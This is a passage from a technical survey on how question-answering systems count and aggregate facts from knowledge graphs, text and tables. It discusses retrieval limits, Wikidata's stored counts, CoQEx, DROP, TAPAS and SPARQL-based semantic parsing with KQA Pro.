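Even a model that counts perfectly cannot count facts that are missing from its prompt. If a set has $n$ members and the system keeps $k$ facts from the hop that reaches them, the prompt contains at most $\min(n, k)$ members. In Mintaka, the answer to the question of how many cities have hosted the Summer Olympics is 23. With ten facts per hop, the model can count at most 10 cities, so if it answers 23, it has recalled or guessed the number. Going through the individual Games to their cities does not help, because the second hop also supplies only ten facts, and some of those may repeat a city.

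Better ranking would not help either, because Rigel gives the same weight to triples that share a subject and a relation. If the 23 cities are all one hop from the same node, the choice of ten is arbitrary. Mintaka may make large sets even harder, because its workers had to supply five names, and training on those five would treat the other 18 cities as wrong answers.

*NGDBench* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how retrieval limits what a language model can count. A graph of AI agents' tasks records 12 tools for planning a last-minute trip to Hawaii. The retrieval system found only some of them, and the language model counted what it had been given and answered 3. The paper also shows why a correct count is weak evidence that a system found the relevant facts. Another system correctly answered that a step in drawing a cube has one outcome, although its search had returned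 only unrelated software documentation.

The obvious remedy is a larger $k$, which newer models handle better than those tested in 2023. Most models in that year's KAPING experiments did best with five or ten facts, and OPT got much worse with 15 or 30. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 125 questions over Wikidata. Adding irrelevant triples, up to 200 in all, made no measurable difference. Removing the triples that lead to the answer cut the score from 0.627 to 0.231 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the models could also use their own knowledge.

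For counting, this is a reason to fetch too many facts rather than too few. A limit of ten is now mostly the system designer's choice. But Canedo reports results by number of hops rather than by operation, and built the prompts from correct queries instead of running a search. The experiment shows that current models can ignore surplus facts, but it doesn't show whether they can count the relevant ones.

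### Newer systems and what they measure

Many later systems put graph facts in a prompt, but few papers report how well these systems answer count questions. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs* leaves counts out of its main question set on the grounds that a language model can usually handle aggregation once it has all the relevant paths. *Reranking Answers of Large Language Models with Knowledge Graphs* (2026) uses Mintaka but excludes its count and yes/no questions. In *KG-Reasoner*, Wang and Yu (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to search a graph repeatedly as it reasons and to back up when a path fails. The model reached 93.2% on WebQuestionsSP and 78.1% on ComplexWebQuestions, but those are hits@1 scores, which require only one correct entity per question.

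A system can find one correct entity much more often than it finds the complete set. *Less but Sufficient* (2026) uses knowledge of relations to pick a small set of facts, much as Rigel does. In one result on 900 MetaQA questions, its hit rate was 96.5%, but only 72.4% of answers matched exactly. Retrieval scores can hide the same gap. In *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction and Robust Evidence Retrieval for Indian Knowledge Systems* (2026), graph search usually ranked a relevant item at or near the top for counting questions, yet fewer than half of its top five results were relevant. Adding other sources improved recall, which matters more for a count.

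Two studies do report aggregation separately, and in both, performance is much worse than on lookup. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) compares ways of answering 20 questions over company records, five of which require aggregation, with three attempts at each question. Graph retrieval solved 14 of the 15 other questions on every attempt, but passed only 6 of the 15 attempts at aggregation. A model that wrote database queries passed all 15 aggregation attempts. The paper's summary of one failure is "Right entity, wrong aggregate." Five aggregation questions are too few for a precise rate, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

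Li and colleagues used over 25,000 aggregation questions on five graphs. On a graph of financial transactions, they put the 15 triples most similar to the question in the prompt. The median error was about 160 times the correct value, compared with roughly a tenth of the correct value for three models that wrote queries. They attribute the error to the cut-off at 15 triples, but that can't fully explain it, because an undercount is never off by more than 100%. Many answers must have been far too high, or the correct values close to zero. They had also deliberately corrupted the graph. On questions whose answers were unaffected by the corruption, the prompting method's median error was zero, but its average error was still far larger than that of the models that wrote queries.

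Comparisons need only a few facts, so the ceiling should matter less for them, but a graph may also add little. *Anchored Confabulation* (2026) reports that graph retrieval helped with questions that pass through an intermediate entity but not with comparisons, where ordinary text search can find the two facts separately.

A model that can retrieve more facts as it works is not limited to a fixed $k$. *Beyond Vector Similarity* (2026) uses the term "degree blindness" for ordinary retrieval's inability to count the links at a node. It tests Claude Haiku 4.5 with tools for exploring a graph, including one that lists every entity. The model found the one customer that a flood had not affected, which requires checking the complete set. The graph had only four customers, so a single call returned them all.

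## Counts stored as facts: the Wikidata experiment

A knowledge graph can store a count as a fact. Wikidata contains the triple (Neneh Cherry, number of children, 3), so a system can answer "How many children does Neneh Cherry have?" by following one relation.

Darari, Ongris and colleagues, in *Leveraging Knowledge Graphs to Mitigate Counting Hallucinations* (2025), tested how much these stored counts help language models. They first asked two models about Cherry without supplying any facts. Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google, answered that she had four children and made up names and partners for them. Claude Sonnet 4 also answered four.

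To see what else Wikidata could answer this way, Darari and colleagues searched its properties, which is Wikidata's term for relations. Of more than 12,000 properties, about 2,300 hold a quantity or link to another entity. The researchers read through those and kept the ones whose value is a whole number of things that someone could in principle list. This left 169, including the numbers of episodes, employees, participants and wins. Software can't easily make this selection by looking for whole numbers because, as Ghosh (2024) points out in *Count Information*, an episode's number within a series is also a whole number but gives a position rather than a count.

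### From a question to a stored number

Darari and colleagues sampled entities that have one of the 169 properties and used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to write three versions of a question for each, such as "How many seasons does *Touched by an Angel* have?" The full set has over 10,000 entries and 30,000 questions. They tested one question from each of 1,000 random entries and accepted only the exact number in Wikidata as correct.

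They compared two methods that begin the same way. A language model picks out the name the question is about, and Wikidata's search function returns the entity that best matches it.

The first method then translates the question into SPARQL. It compares the question with the names and descriptions of the 2,300 properties and gives the language model the closest matches, the entity and some example queries. The model writes a query, and Wikidata runs it. For Donald Trump's children, a correct query is `SELECT ?n WHERE { wd:Q22686 wdt:P1971 ?n }`, where Q22686 is Trump, P1971 is "number of children" and `?n` is the unknown value.

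The second method fetches every direct fact about the entity, writes each one out in English, and puts them all in the prompt. The earlier experiments with Rigel kept only ten facts per hop, but this method has no such limit, so the stored count is in the prompt if the method has the right entity.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| From memory | 2.6% | 14.1% |
| SPARQL query | 45.9% | 65.3% |
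| Facts in the prompt | 62.7% | 77.6% |
| SPARQL query, right entity supplied | 65.4% | 82.8% |
| Facts in the prompt, right entity supplied | 98.6% | 99.1% |

Both models were almost always correct when the prompt contained the right entity and its facts, so nearly all the errors of the second method came from not finding the right entity. Assuming a wrong entity almost never leads to the right number, DeepSeek found the right one for about 78% of the questions (77.6/99.1), and Llama for about 64%. These rates roughly predict the SPARQL scores too. For DeepSeek, 78% of 82.8% is 65%, which matches the actual score. For Llama, the prediction is 42% and the actual score was 45.9%.

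Both models used the same search function, so the difference between 64% and 78% must come from how well they picked out the name. Many of the remaining errors probably come from ambiguous names. If a television series shared its title with a film, the word "seasons" in the question would show which one was meant, but the search function receives only the title.

Even with the right entity supplied, the SPARQL method scored 33 points below the other method for Llama and 16 points below it for DeepSeek. With SPARQL, the model has to choose the right property and write a valid query, whereas with the facts in the prompt it only has to recognise the relevant line. The results don't show how many of the failed queries used the wrong property. A stronger model would probably write better queries, but it could not make the search function use the rest of the question.

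### Lookup rather than counting

The correct answers in this test came from the same properties that the systems read, so the 99% score shows that even a small model can find a number in a list of facts and copy it, not that it can count. Deleting the stored number from the prompt and leaving the children's names would test counting, but Darari and colleagues deliberately limited their study to counts that Wikidata already records.

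The scores from memory also need careful interpretation. One question is about how many branches the Arab African International Bank has. Wikidata records 99, so a model that answered 100 or gave a more recent figure would be marked wrong. The 14.1% therefore reflects both ignorance of obscure facts and differences from Wikidata on facts that change.

Every test question also had a stored count, which is unusual in Wikidata. Mirza and colleagues found in 2018 that Wikidata recorded how many children a person had for only 0.2% of the people in it. In 2024, Ghosh found 7,653 people with both a stored child count and at least one listed child, about one in 800 of the 6.3 million people in Wikidata at the time.

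A stored count also answers only the question that its property was designed for. Suppose the example graph recorded the cast sizes of D's two films, F1 and F2, as 2 each. The number of actors across both films is

$$|F_1 \cup F_2| = |F_1| + |F_2| - |F_1 \cap F_2|.$$

The stored counts supply the first two terms, but the last requires the names. From the cast sizes alone, the answer could be 2, 3 or 4. Darari and colleagues mention one advantage of stored counts, which is that they can record a total when a company or family publishes it but keeps the individual names private.

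### Why the numbers disagree

The answer to a counting question can come from a count stored in the graph, from counting the members the graph lists, or from a number stated in text. These numbers often disagree. Wikidata stored the correct total of seven children for President Garfield but listed only some of them. In 2024, it listed nine children for Charlie Chaplin and stored a total of 11.

Ghosh compared the number of listed children with the stored count for all 7,653 people who had both. The two numbers matched for only 30% of them. The list was too short for more than 68% and too long for just over 1%. These people may not be typical, because an editor has more reason to record a total when the list is incomplete.

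Text often states how many of something there are when the knowledge graph lists none of them. Mirza and colleagues had an expert read the Wikipedia articles on 200 randomly chosen people and compare the articles with Wikidata.

| Source | People with information about children | Children per person, averaged over all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers stated in the article | 12% | 0.35 |
| Names given in the article | 7% | 0.18 |
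| Children listed in Wikidata | 2.5% | 0.03 |

Counting the names in the articles would therefore have found only about half of the children that the stated numbers cover.

Mirza and colleagues built a system called CINEX to extract such numbers from Wikipedia so that Wikidata could store them. CINEX is trained on sentences whose numbers match Wikidata's lists, so incomplete lists can mislead it. If Wikidata lists only three of Trump's five children, this matching would select "owns three golf resorts" as a sentence about his children and miss "five children". CINEX reduces the problem by training on better-known people, whose lists tend to be more complete, and by leaving out most numbers larger than the listed count. Even so, only 50% of its predictions for the number of children were correct. For example, it predicted that Barack Obama had one child, based on a sentence about his "first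 daughter".

#### Missing and repeated members

According to Wikidata's glossary, the presence of one item does not mean that all similar items are there, and the underlying software has no indicator of completeness. Some omissions are deliberate, since editors may leave out people who are not notable or whose privacy they want to protect.

Missing members can also reverse a comparison. Ghosh counted the songs credited to four songwriters in Wikidata and estimated the true totals from MusicBrainz, a music database.

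| Songwriter | Songs in Wikidata | Estimated total | Share in Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Lennon | 217 | 400 | 54% |
| Bob Dylan | 150 | 1,000 | 15% |
| Gulzar | 112 | 500 | 22% |
| Dolly Parton | 33 | 700 | 5% |

Lennon has the most songs in Wikidata but the fewest in the estimates. A system that counted the Wikidata entries perfectly would therefore answer wrongly when asked which of the four wrote the most songs.

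When a graph lacks a relation entirely, a count that depends on it returns zero, which looks the same as a true zero. In *GenSPARQL*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a graph of the 2026 football World Cup that has no playing positions. A query for the positions of Argentina's players returns nothing, so a count of the team's defenders would be zero. Their system fills such gaps during the query by asking a language model for each player's position. Three open-weight models gave the right position for 55% to 59% of the players they answered for, compared with 33% for always answering "midfielder". A count based on these answers would miss some defenders and include some players who are not defenders.

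Repeated members make a count too high. A bug report on Wikimedia Phabricator, the issue tracker for Wikidata and its sister projects, describes an entry that listed the same child twice. A query can ignore a repeated link to one node, but it will count a person twice if the graph has two nodes for that person.

#### Scope and dates

Two sources can also count different sets. The definition of the *child* property, as CityGraph's *child (P40)* reproduces it, excludes stepchildren. Neneh Cherry has a stepson, the musician Marlon Roudette, so a source that includes him could reasonably give the answer as four. (Gemma's invented names suggest that it did not reach four this way.)

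The same problem affects much larger sets. Ghosh's query for Nobel laureates returned only 906 people because Wikidata did not class the economics prize as a kind of Nobel Prize. Web pages that include economics gave totals of 965 individuals or 975 laureates. Lennon's 217 songs pose a different problem, because Wikidata does not consistently record which ones he wrote for the Beatles.

Many counts also change over time. Ghosh and colleagues examined 322 count questions, most of them from search suggestions. They judged that half had answers that change almost continuously, such as numbers of employees, and that only 30% had answers that never change. A stored count can go out of date even when editors keep the corresponding list current, because adding a child to a person's list of children does not update the stored total.

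Wikidata does not record that *child* and *number of children* describe the same set. Ghosh's CounQER system looks for such pairs by checking whether two properties occur together, whether their values rise and fall together, and whether their names are similar. It found 25 pairs in Wikidata's main facts. Given such a pair, a question-answering system could compare the length of the list with the stored count before replying. A list shorter than the stored count suggests missing members, while a longer one suggests repeated members or an outdated total.

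### How CoQEx reconciles numbers from text

Web pages offer many more numbers than Wikidata, but those numbers also conflict. A search for the number of songs Lennon wrote returns "around 70" for the Beatles, "roughly 150" on his own and "almost 200" with Paul McCartney. CoQEx, a system from Ghosh and colleagues, takes a question and a set of search snippets and tries to produce one number, explain the others, and give examples of the things counted.

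First, a language model trained on count questions marks the phrase in each snippet that best answers the question and gives it a confidence score. CoQEx discards phrases with low scores and converts the rest to whole numbers. It then takes their weighted median, the smallest number at which the running total of the scores reaches half of their sum.

| Number | Confidence | Running total |
|---|---|---|
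| 150 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 160 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 180 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| 180 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| 210 | 0.3 | 2.8 |

Half of 2.8 is 1.4, so the answer is 160. The most confident single answer would be 150, and the most frequent would be 180.

CoQEx then sorts the other phrases by their meaning and by how close their numbers are to the chosen number. For "How many languages are spoken in Indonesia?", the chosen number might be 700. "About 750 dialects" has a similar meaning and is within 30% of 700, so CoQEx treats it as another estimate of the same total. It treats "5 official languages" as a subgroup and "85 million native speakers" as a count of something else.

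CoQEx finds example members by replacing "how many" with "which" in the question and running a similar model on the snippets again. It extracts names from the answers and ranks them higher if the text gives evidence that they are the right type of thing, such as a language.

Ghosh and colleagues compared CoQEx with Google's direct answers and with QAnswer, which turns questions into SPARQL queries and counts the results. They accepted any number within 10% of the reference answer.

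| System | Questions answered | Answers within 10% | Share of all questions answered within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAnswer | 96.2% | 6.6% | 6% |
| Google's direct answers | 18.3% | 93.2% | 17% |
| CoQEx | 84.7% | 37.7% | 32% |

Google's precision is misleading because Google answered about 59 of the 322 questions, and for 50 of those the reference answer had come from its own knowledge graph. QAnswer's low score partly reflects the choice of questions, since counting in the graph works better when the question matches the way the graph stores its facts. On another set, built from SPARQL queries, 45.0% of QAnswer's answers were within 10% of the reference answer, compared with 13.6% for CoQEx.

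The weighted median contributed little: it put 37.7% of CoQEx's answers within 10% of the true count, compared with 37.0% for taking the most confident number. Reconciling numbers cannot help much when most of the snippets are about the wrong set. When asked for the number of Lennon's Beatles songs, CoQEx answered 73 and listed "22 songs" as a subgroup, although that snippet was about George Harrison. It also ranked "John Lennon's" and "Beatles" as the top two songs.

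Text was more useful for counting King Solomon's wives. Knowledge graphs listed two of them, while CoQEx found the traditional figure of 700 in several snippets.

Ghosh and colleagues also asked 500 people to judge whether CoQEx's counts were correct, using five correct and five incorrect answers. Their precision was 55% when they saw only the number, 56% when they also saw example members, and 71% when they saw the number with examples, related phrases and a source snippet. A few correct examples can show what kind of thing a system counted, but not whether it counted all of them.

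## Models that choose among built-in operations: DROP and TAPAS

Asked for the second Marvel film in chronological order, Rigel found a path from the Marvel Cinematic Universe to all of its films but could not pick out the second. Sen and colleagues noted that it only needed to put the films in order and take the second. They proposed adding operations like these to a model and training it to select the right one for each question. Other researchers had already tried this on text passages and tables rather than knowledge graphs.

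### DROP and NAQANet

*DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced a reading test of 96,567 questions. Each question comes with a Wikipedia passage of about 200 words, often a summary of an American football game or a piece of history. Crowd workers wrote the questions and could submit only those that an existing reading model, BiDAF, got wrong. In a sample of 350 questions, 29% needed subtraction, 17% counting and 12% sorting. One question asks which kicker kicked the most field goals. BiDAF answered "Matt Prater", but the passage describes one field goal by Prater and three by John Kasay. To answer correctly, a system has to collect all four field goals, group them by kicker and compare the totals.

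Reading models of the time answered by copying a span, a continuous stretch of the passage. For 45% of DROP's training questions, no span of the passage is the answer. Dua and colleagues therefore built NAQANet, which can answer in four ways:

- copy a span from the passage
- copy a span from the question, which often contains the options in a comparison
- choose a count from 0 to 9
- give each number in the passage a plus sign, a minus sign or a zero, and add up the result

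NAQANet first predicts which of these kinds of answer the question needs, then takes the best answer of that kind. The training data contain only the answers, not how to derive them, so a program searches for every way of getting the right answer, such as a matching span or two numbers with the right difference. Training then raises the combined probability of all the ways it found, including any that give the right answer by coincidence.

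The scores below are F1, which here measures word overlap with the reference answer and is zero if a number is wrong.

| System | F1 on DROP |
|---|---|
| QANet, the reader underneath NAQANet | 28.4% |
| BERT, the best existing system tested | 32.7% |
| QANet with counts | 32.8% |
| QANet with addition and subtraction | 43.0% |
| NAQANet, with all four kinds of answer | 47.0% |
| People | 96.4% |

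Arithmetic contributed about 15 points to NAQANet's score, and counting about 4. The difference partly reflects how often the questions need each operation, but the count option is also crude. It takes a weighted average of the vectors for the words in the passage and uses it to pick one of ten possible counts, without selecting the items to be counted. As with diluted attention, neighbouring counts are hard to tell apart unless earlier layers have tallied the items. In one passage, three ethnic groups in Skopje had fewer than 10,000 members, but NAQANet answered 2, and its output doesn't show which group it missed.

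Errors in arithmetic are easier to trace. One passage says the Great Turkish War began in 1683 and lasted 15 years. When asked what year the war ended, NAQANet found both numbers but subtracted instead of adding, and answered 1668.

*A Multi-Type Multi-Span Network for Reading Comprehension that Requires Discrete Reasoning* (2019) continued this approach, using a separate prediction method for each type of answer.

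### How TAPAS counts cells

In a table, unlike a passage, the items to be counted are already in separate cells. *TAPAS* (Herzig, Nowak and colleagues, 2020) uses this structure. The model, built on BERT, reads the question and the whole table as one sequence of tokens. Each token carries markers for its row, its column and, if the cell holds a number or date, its rank within the column. The ranks are meant to help with superlatives, because TAPAS has no "maximum" operation. To find the most expensive film, for example, it must select that film's cell.

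TAPAS assigns a probability of being selected to each cell in one column, and a probability to each of four options: no operation, count, sum and average. To answer a question, it selects the cells with probabilities above 0.5 and applies the most likely option to them. If that option is no operation, the selected cells are the answer.

The 0.5 threshold would block training. Raising a cell's probability from 0.8 to 0.81 changes nothing in the answer, so there is no gradient to follow. During training, TAPAS therefore uses soft versions of the operations. If cell $c$ has probability $p_c$ and holds the value $v_c$, they are

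$$\text{count} = \sum_c p_c, \qquad \text{sum} = \sum_c p_c v_c, \qquad \text{average} = \frac{\sum_c p_c v_c}{\sum_c p_c}.$$

Suppose a table lists four films, three of them by director D, and the question is how many films D directed. TAPAS has selected the budget column, which works as well as any other for counting rows.

| Film | Director | Budget | Probability of selection | Above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
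| F1 | D | 8 million | 0.9 | yes |
| F2 | D | 12 million | 0.9 | yes |
| F3 | D | 20 million | 0.8 | yes |
| F4 | E | 5 million | 0.1 | no |

The soft count is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 2.7, which is the average number of cells one would get by including each cell at random with its own probability. The hard count, which TAPAS gives as its answer, is 3.

In training, TAPAS knows only that the answer is 3. Nobody has told it which cells to select or that the question calls for a count. It computes all three soft results, which are 2.7 for the count, 34.5 for the sum and about 12.8 for the average (in millions, where they are budgets), and weights them by the current probabilities of the operations. If those are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the prediction is

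$$0.7 \times 2.7 + 0.2 \times 34.5 + 0.1 \times 12.8 \approx 10.1.$$

This is far above 3, and the gradient lowers it by moving weight from sum and average to count. The model learns the operation from the answer alone, much as Rigel learns relations.

The cells are harder to learn this way. Once count has nearly all the weight, the prediction is 2.7, which is slightly too low. Every cell adds to the total in the same way, so the gradient raises the probability of F4 along with those of D's films. Any three cells would give the right answer, and only other questions can teach the model which ones belong. Even so, it mostly learned to pick the right cells. Herzig and colleagues checked 200 predictions by hand and found that, where TAPAS had reached a correct answer through an operation, it had selected the right cells 96% of the time. (In 14% of these cases there was only one cell to select.)

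Soft and hard results can also differ. If ten cells each have a probability of 0.3, the soft count is 3 but the hard count is 0. The soft average is even more prone to this mismatch, because halving every probability leaves it unchanged. Herzig and colleagues reduce the problem by rescaling the scores behind the probabilities, which pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1. TAPAS had selected no cells in 13% of the errors they examined, and this mismatch may be one reason.

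Adding up a vector like Rigel's would not have worked the same way, because its entries count paths, so an actor in two films counts twice. In TAPAS, each cell adds at most 1 to the total, and training corrects the total by comparing it with the true count. The total is still a count of cells rather than of distinct things. A table with one row per role would list actor B twice, and because TAPAS has no operation for removing duplicates, it would have to learn to leave out one of B's cells.

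### What the built-in operations added

Herzig and colleagues tested TAPAS on three sets of table questions. WikiSQL consists of paraphrased database queries. WikiTableQuestions has 22,033 questions that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia tables, including comparisons, superlatives and arithmetic. SQA splits some of those questions into sequences of simpler ones, none of which needs aggregation.

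| Test | Best earlier system | TAPAS |
|---|---|---|
| WikiSQL | 83.9% | 83.6% |
| WikiTableQuestions | 44.5% | 48.7% |
| SQA | 55.1% | 67.2% |

TAPAS scored 42.6% on WikiTableQuestions when trained only on that dataset's questions, and 48.7% when it was first trained on WikiSQL. Its largest gain was on SQA, where the operations are not used, so much of its success came from reading tables well.

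To measure how much the operations contribute, Herzig and colleagues trained a version of TAPAS that could only select cells. Accuracy fell from 29.0% to 23.1% on WikiTableQuestions, where both scores are low because they shortened the pre-training for this comparison. On WikiSQL's count questions, it fell from 66.5% to 28.2%. This larger drop is weaker evidence of counting than it appears, because more than 98% of the aggregations in WikiSQL apply to a single cell or to none, so the right count is nearly always 1 or 0. The cell-selecting version got its 28.2% by copying a 0 or a 1 from elsewhere in the table.

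Removing the rank markers lowered the SQA score by 4.6 points but raised accuracy on WikiTableQuestions by nearly two points, even though that set contains many superlatives.

### A fixed menu and a small table

Both models can answer only questions that fit the operations their designers built in. NAQANet's count option stops at nine, so it could not count the 23 cities that have hosted the Summer Olympics. TAPAS can count past nine but cannot subtract, so it could not calculate how much more F2 cost than F1. Designers can add operations, but if the model is trained the way TAPAS is, each new operation needs a soft version with a usable gradient.

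Combining operations is a bigger problem than adding new ones, because TAPAS applies one operation to one set of cells. Herzig and colleagues give the example "number of actors with an average rating higher than 4", which requires averaging each actor's ratings and then counting the actors whose average is above 4. They found no errors of this kind in their sample, which they take as a sign that the test questions seldom combine operations.

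The table also has to fit into the input with the question, and TAPAS was limited to 512 tokens, enough for perhaps a few dozen short rows. Oversized tables accounted for 10% of the errors on WikiTableQuestions. TAPAS could not answer questions that need several tables.

### Table questions after TAPAS

General language models, which either write out their working or write a program, have since replaced most of these designs. *MoCA-Agent* (Abdallah, Elmadany and colleagues, 2026) compares results on WikiTableQuestions. TAPEX, a specialised table model from 2021, scored 59.1%, and Chain-of-Table, which prompts a general model to work through a table in steps, scored 67.3% in 2024. The paper's own system scored 81.4%. It has copies of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model vote on which facts and formulas to trust, then writes a Python program from those that pass the vote.

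Much of that rise came from better general models. *TabTracer* (2026) reports 78.6% for Qwen3-32B given only the table and the question, with no menu of operations and no program. An instruction to reason step by step raised this only to 80.5%, but it raised the older Qwen2.5-72B from 55.1% to 75.1%. Flaws in the dataset account for some of the remaining errors. Ambiguous questions, wrong labels and missing information explained 12% of TAPAS's errors, and TAPAS got about half the questions wrong, so roughly 6% of the set may be unanswerable as it stands.

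Long tables are still difficult for language models. *TableRoute* (2026) tested three models from 2024, including GPT-4o mini, and found an average accuracy of 76% on tables of up to about 2,000 tokens and 64% on tables of more than about 6,000. Accuracy fell most on questions that needed aggregation or computation. *CRAFT* (2026) found a similar decline on WikiTableQuestions but no clear effect of table size on checking claims against a table. A model usually needs only a few cells to check a claim, but it needs every relevant cell to compute a total.

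Models can struggle with totals even in a short table. *DenTab* (2026) gave open-weight models perfect copies of the tables in dental cost estimates. The best model on simple lookups got 99% right, but no model exceeded 55% on the hardest category, which requires several steps of arithmetic. Stronger models do better when they can reason first. On the financial spreadsheets of *FinSheet-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.2's score rose from 57.7% to 80.4% with reasoning turned on, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 82.4%.

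Company databases can be far larger than anything in these tests. *OpenTableRAG* (2026) answers questions over a collection in which half the tables have more than about 151,000 rows. It correctly answered over 60% of the questions about these larger tables. Its most common error overall was picking the wrong table.

### DROP after NAQANet

Strong models now get similar scores on DROP. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports F1 scores of 92.2% for R1, 90.2% for OpenAI's o1 and 83.7% for GPT-4o. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), three base models, which have not been trained as assistants, score between 88.2% and 88.7%, although the largest scores nearly twice as high as the oldest on a test of factual recall. Smaller models still vary widely, from about 30% to 72% in *Think Twice* (2026).

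All these scores are below the human score of 96.4%, which Dua and colleagues measured by answering 560 of the questions themselves. Most of the gap probably comes from flaws in the test. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues examined 250 DROP questions, discarded 41 as badly written and corrected the answers to six more. o1 at its highest reasoning setting made no errors on the remaining 209. Across all the models they tested, flaws in the questions or answers accounted for 77% of the apparent errors.

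The official scoring adds more noise. *Operadic consistency* (2026) notes that the scorer does not convert number words to digits, so "five" does not match "5". It also notes that for 139 of 403 questions, the annotators' alternative answers disagree with the reference answer. A gap of a few points between two strong models may therefore reflect how they word their answers.

Vendrow and colleagues found one real weakness in how models choose the operation. When asked which of two events happened second, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two other models named the earlier one more than 85% of the time. In one case, Gemini correctly determined that the Russians had blocked Azov before the Treaty of Constantinople, but still answered with the blockade.

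## Writing the operation into a query or program: KQA Pro and its successors

TAPAS can apply one operation from a short list to one set of cells. A query language removes both limits because a query can nest one operation inside another, and the database carries out each operation exactly. The model's task is to translate the question into a query, which is called semantic parsing.

### Counting and sorting in SPARQL

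This query counts the actors in the films of director D:

```sparql
PREFIX ex: <urn:example:>
SELECT (COUNT(DISTINCT ?actor) AS ?n)
WHERE {
  ex:D ex:directed ?film .
  ?film ex:stars ?actor .
}
```

The first line defines `ex:` as shorthand for the graph's identifiers, and names that begin with a question mark are variables. The database finds every way of filling in the two variables so that both patterns match stored triples. There are four:

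| ?film | ?actor |
|---|---|
| F1 | A |
| F1 | B |
| F2 | B |
| F2 | C |

`COUNT(DISTINCT ?actor)` counts B once and returns 3. `COUNT(?actor)` counts all four rows and returns 4, the number of paths from D to an actor.

`DISTINCT` also has to be in the right place. `SELECT DISTINCT (COUNT(?actor) AS ?n)` returns 4 because it removes duplicates after counting, when the result is a single row. In *SPARQL-LLM*, Smeros, Emonet and colleagues (2025) found this mistake in the official solution to a contest question about how many unique authors have written science fiction novels.

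The query for the most expensive film sorts instead of counting:

```sparql
PREFIX ex: <urn:example:>
SELECT ?film
WHERE {
  ex:D ex:directed ?film .
  ?film ex:budget ?cost .
}
ORDER BY DESC(?cost)
LIMIT 1
```

`ORDER BY DESC(?cost)` puts the highest budget first, and `LIMIT 1` keeps only that row, so the answer is F2. If D made a third film for 20 million, the same query would return the new film, which no chain of hops can do. (If two films tied for first place, the query would return only one of them.)

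Nesting handles questions that require one operation to use the result of another, such as "How many actors appear in at least two of D's films?"

```sparql
PREFIX ex: <urn:example:>
SELECT (COUNT(?actor) AS ?n)
WHERE {
  { SELECT ?actor
    WHERE { ex:D ex:directed ?film . ?film ex:stars ?actor . }
    GROUP BY ?actor
    HAVING (COUNT(DISTINCT ?film) >= 2) }
}
```

The inner query groups the rows by actor and keeps the actors with two or more films. The outer query counts the remaining actors, which gives 1. The question that TAPAS could not express, about actors with an average rating above 4, needs the same structure with an average in the inner query.

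### KQA Pro and its programs

To learn this kind of translation, a model needs questions paired with queries. *KQA Pro* (Cao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) provides 117,970 such pairs over a small, dense part of Wikidata with 16,960 entities. For each pair, software chose how to describe a set of entities and what to ask about it, then generated a stilted question and its query together. Crowd workers reworded the question, and five others checked each rewording.

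Every question comes with a SPARQL query and a program in KoPL, a language of 27 functions that Cao and colleagues designed for the purpose. A KoPL program lists the steps in the order in which a person might take them. One of the generated count questions asks how many basketball players the Cleveland Cavaliers drafted. Its program has four steps:

| Step | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
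| Find(Cleveland Cavaliers) | the whole graph | the team |
| Relate(drafted by, backward) | the team | everyone whom the team drafted, including LeBron James |
| FilterConcept(basketball player) | those people | the ones whom the graph classes as basketball players |
| Count() | those players | the size of the set |

Relate is a hop, and here it runs backward, from object to subjects, because the triple is (LeBron James, drafted by, Cleveland Cavaliers) and the program starts from the Cavaliers. Count receives a set of entities rather than rows of matches, so a KoPL program can't count duplicates the way a query that omits DISTINCT can. However, Cao and colleagues define Relate for a single starting entity, so a program for D's actors would have to fetch the casts of F1 and F2 separately and merge them with the function Or, which keeps one copy of B.

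Other functions cover the rest of the family. SelectBetween(budget, greater) compares two films, and SelectAmong(budget, largest) picks the most expensive from a set.

Cao and colleagues trained a recurrent network (an older design) and BART (a small pretrained language model) to write the programs. They compared these with three models that use facts from the graph to choose an answer without writing a program.

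| System | All questions | Count | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key-value memory network | 16.6% | 27.3% | 1.2% |
| EmbedKGQA | 28.4% | 32.9% | 11.9% |
| RGCN | 35.1% | 41.9% | 30.0% |
| Recurrent network writing KoPL | 43.9% | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| BART writing SPARQL | 89.7% | 85.8% | 96.1% |
| BART writing KoPL | 90.6% | 86.7% | 95.5% |
| People | 97.5% | 83.3% | 100% |

The three models without a counting step still got 27% to 42% of the counts right, probably because they treat numbers as ordinary answers to choose from, and small numbers are among the most frequent answers in the training questions. When the right answer had not occurred in training, all three scored below 0.1%. A fourth model, SRN, is closer to Rigel because it predicts a chain of relations and can only end at an entity. Cao and colleagues could test it on only 649 of the 11,797 test questions, none of which asked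 for a count, and it answered 12.3% of the 649 correctly.

The human score for counts, 83.3%, is less meaningful than it looks because it is based on only about 24 questions. The experts who set this benchmark answered 200 questions in total by searching the graph, and they got roughly four of the counts wrong.

BART does better than the other models partly because it writes an operation that a database can execute, and partly because it learned from 94,376 worked solutions while they saw only answers. The test questions also came from the same templates as the training questions. When Cao and colleagues trained BART on the shorter programs and tested it on longer ones, its overall score fell from 90.6% to 77.9%. Its score on counting questions fell from 86.7% to 79.2%, while its score on comparisons fell by only two points.

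BART did better on comparisons than on counts throughout, perhaps because a slightly wrong program can still pick the right one of two entities but will usually return the wrong count.

### Finding the identifiers in a large graph

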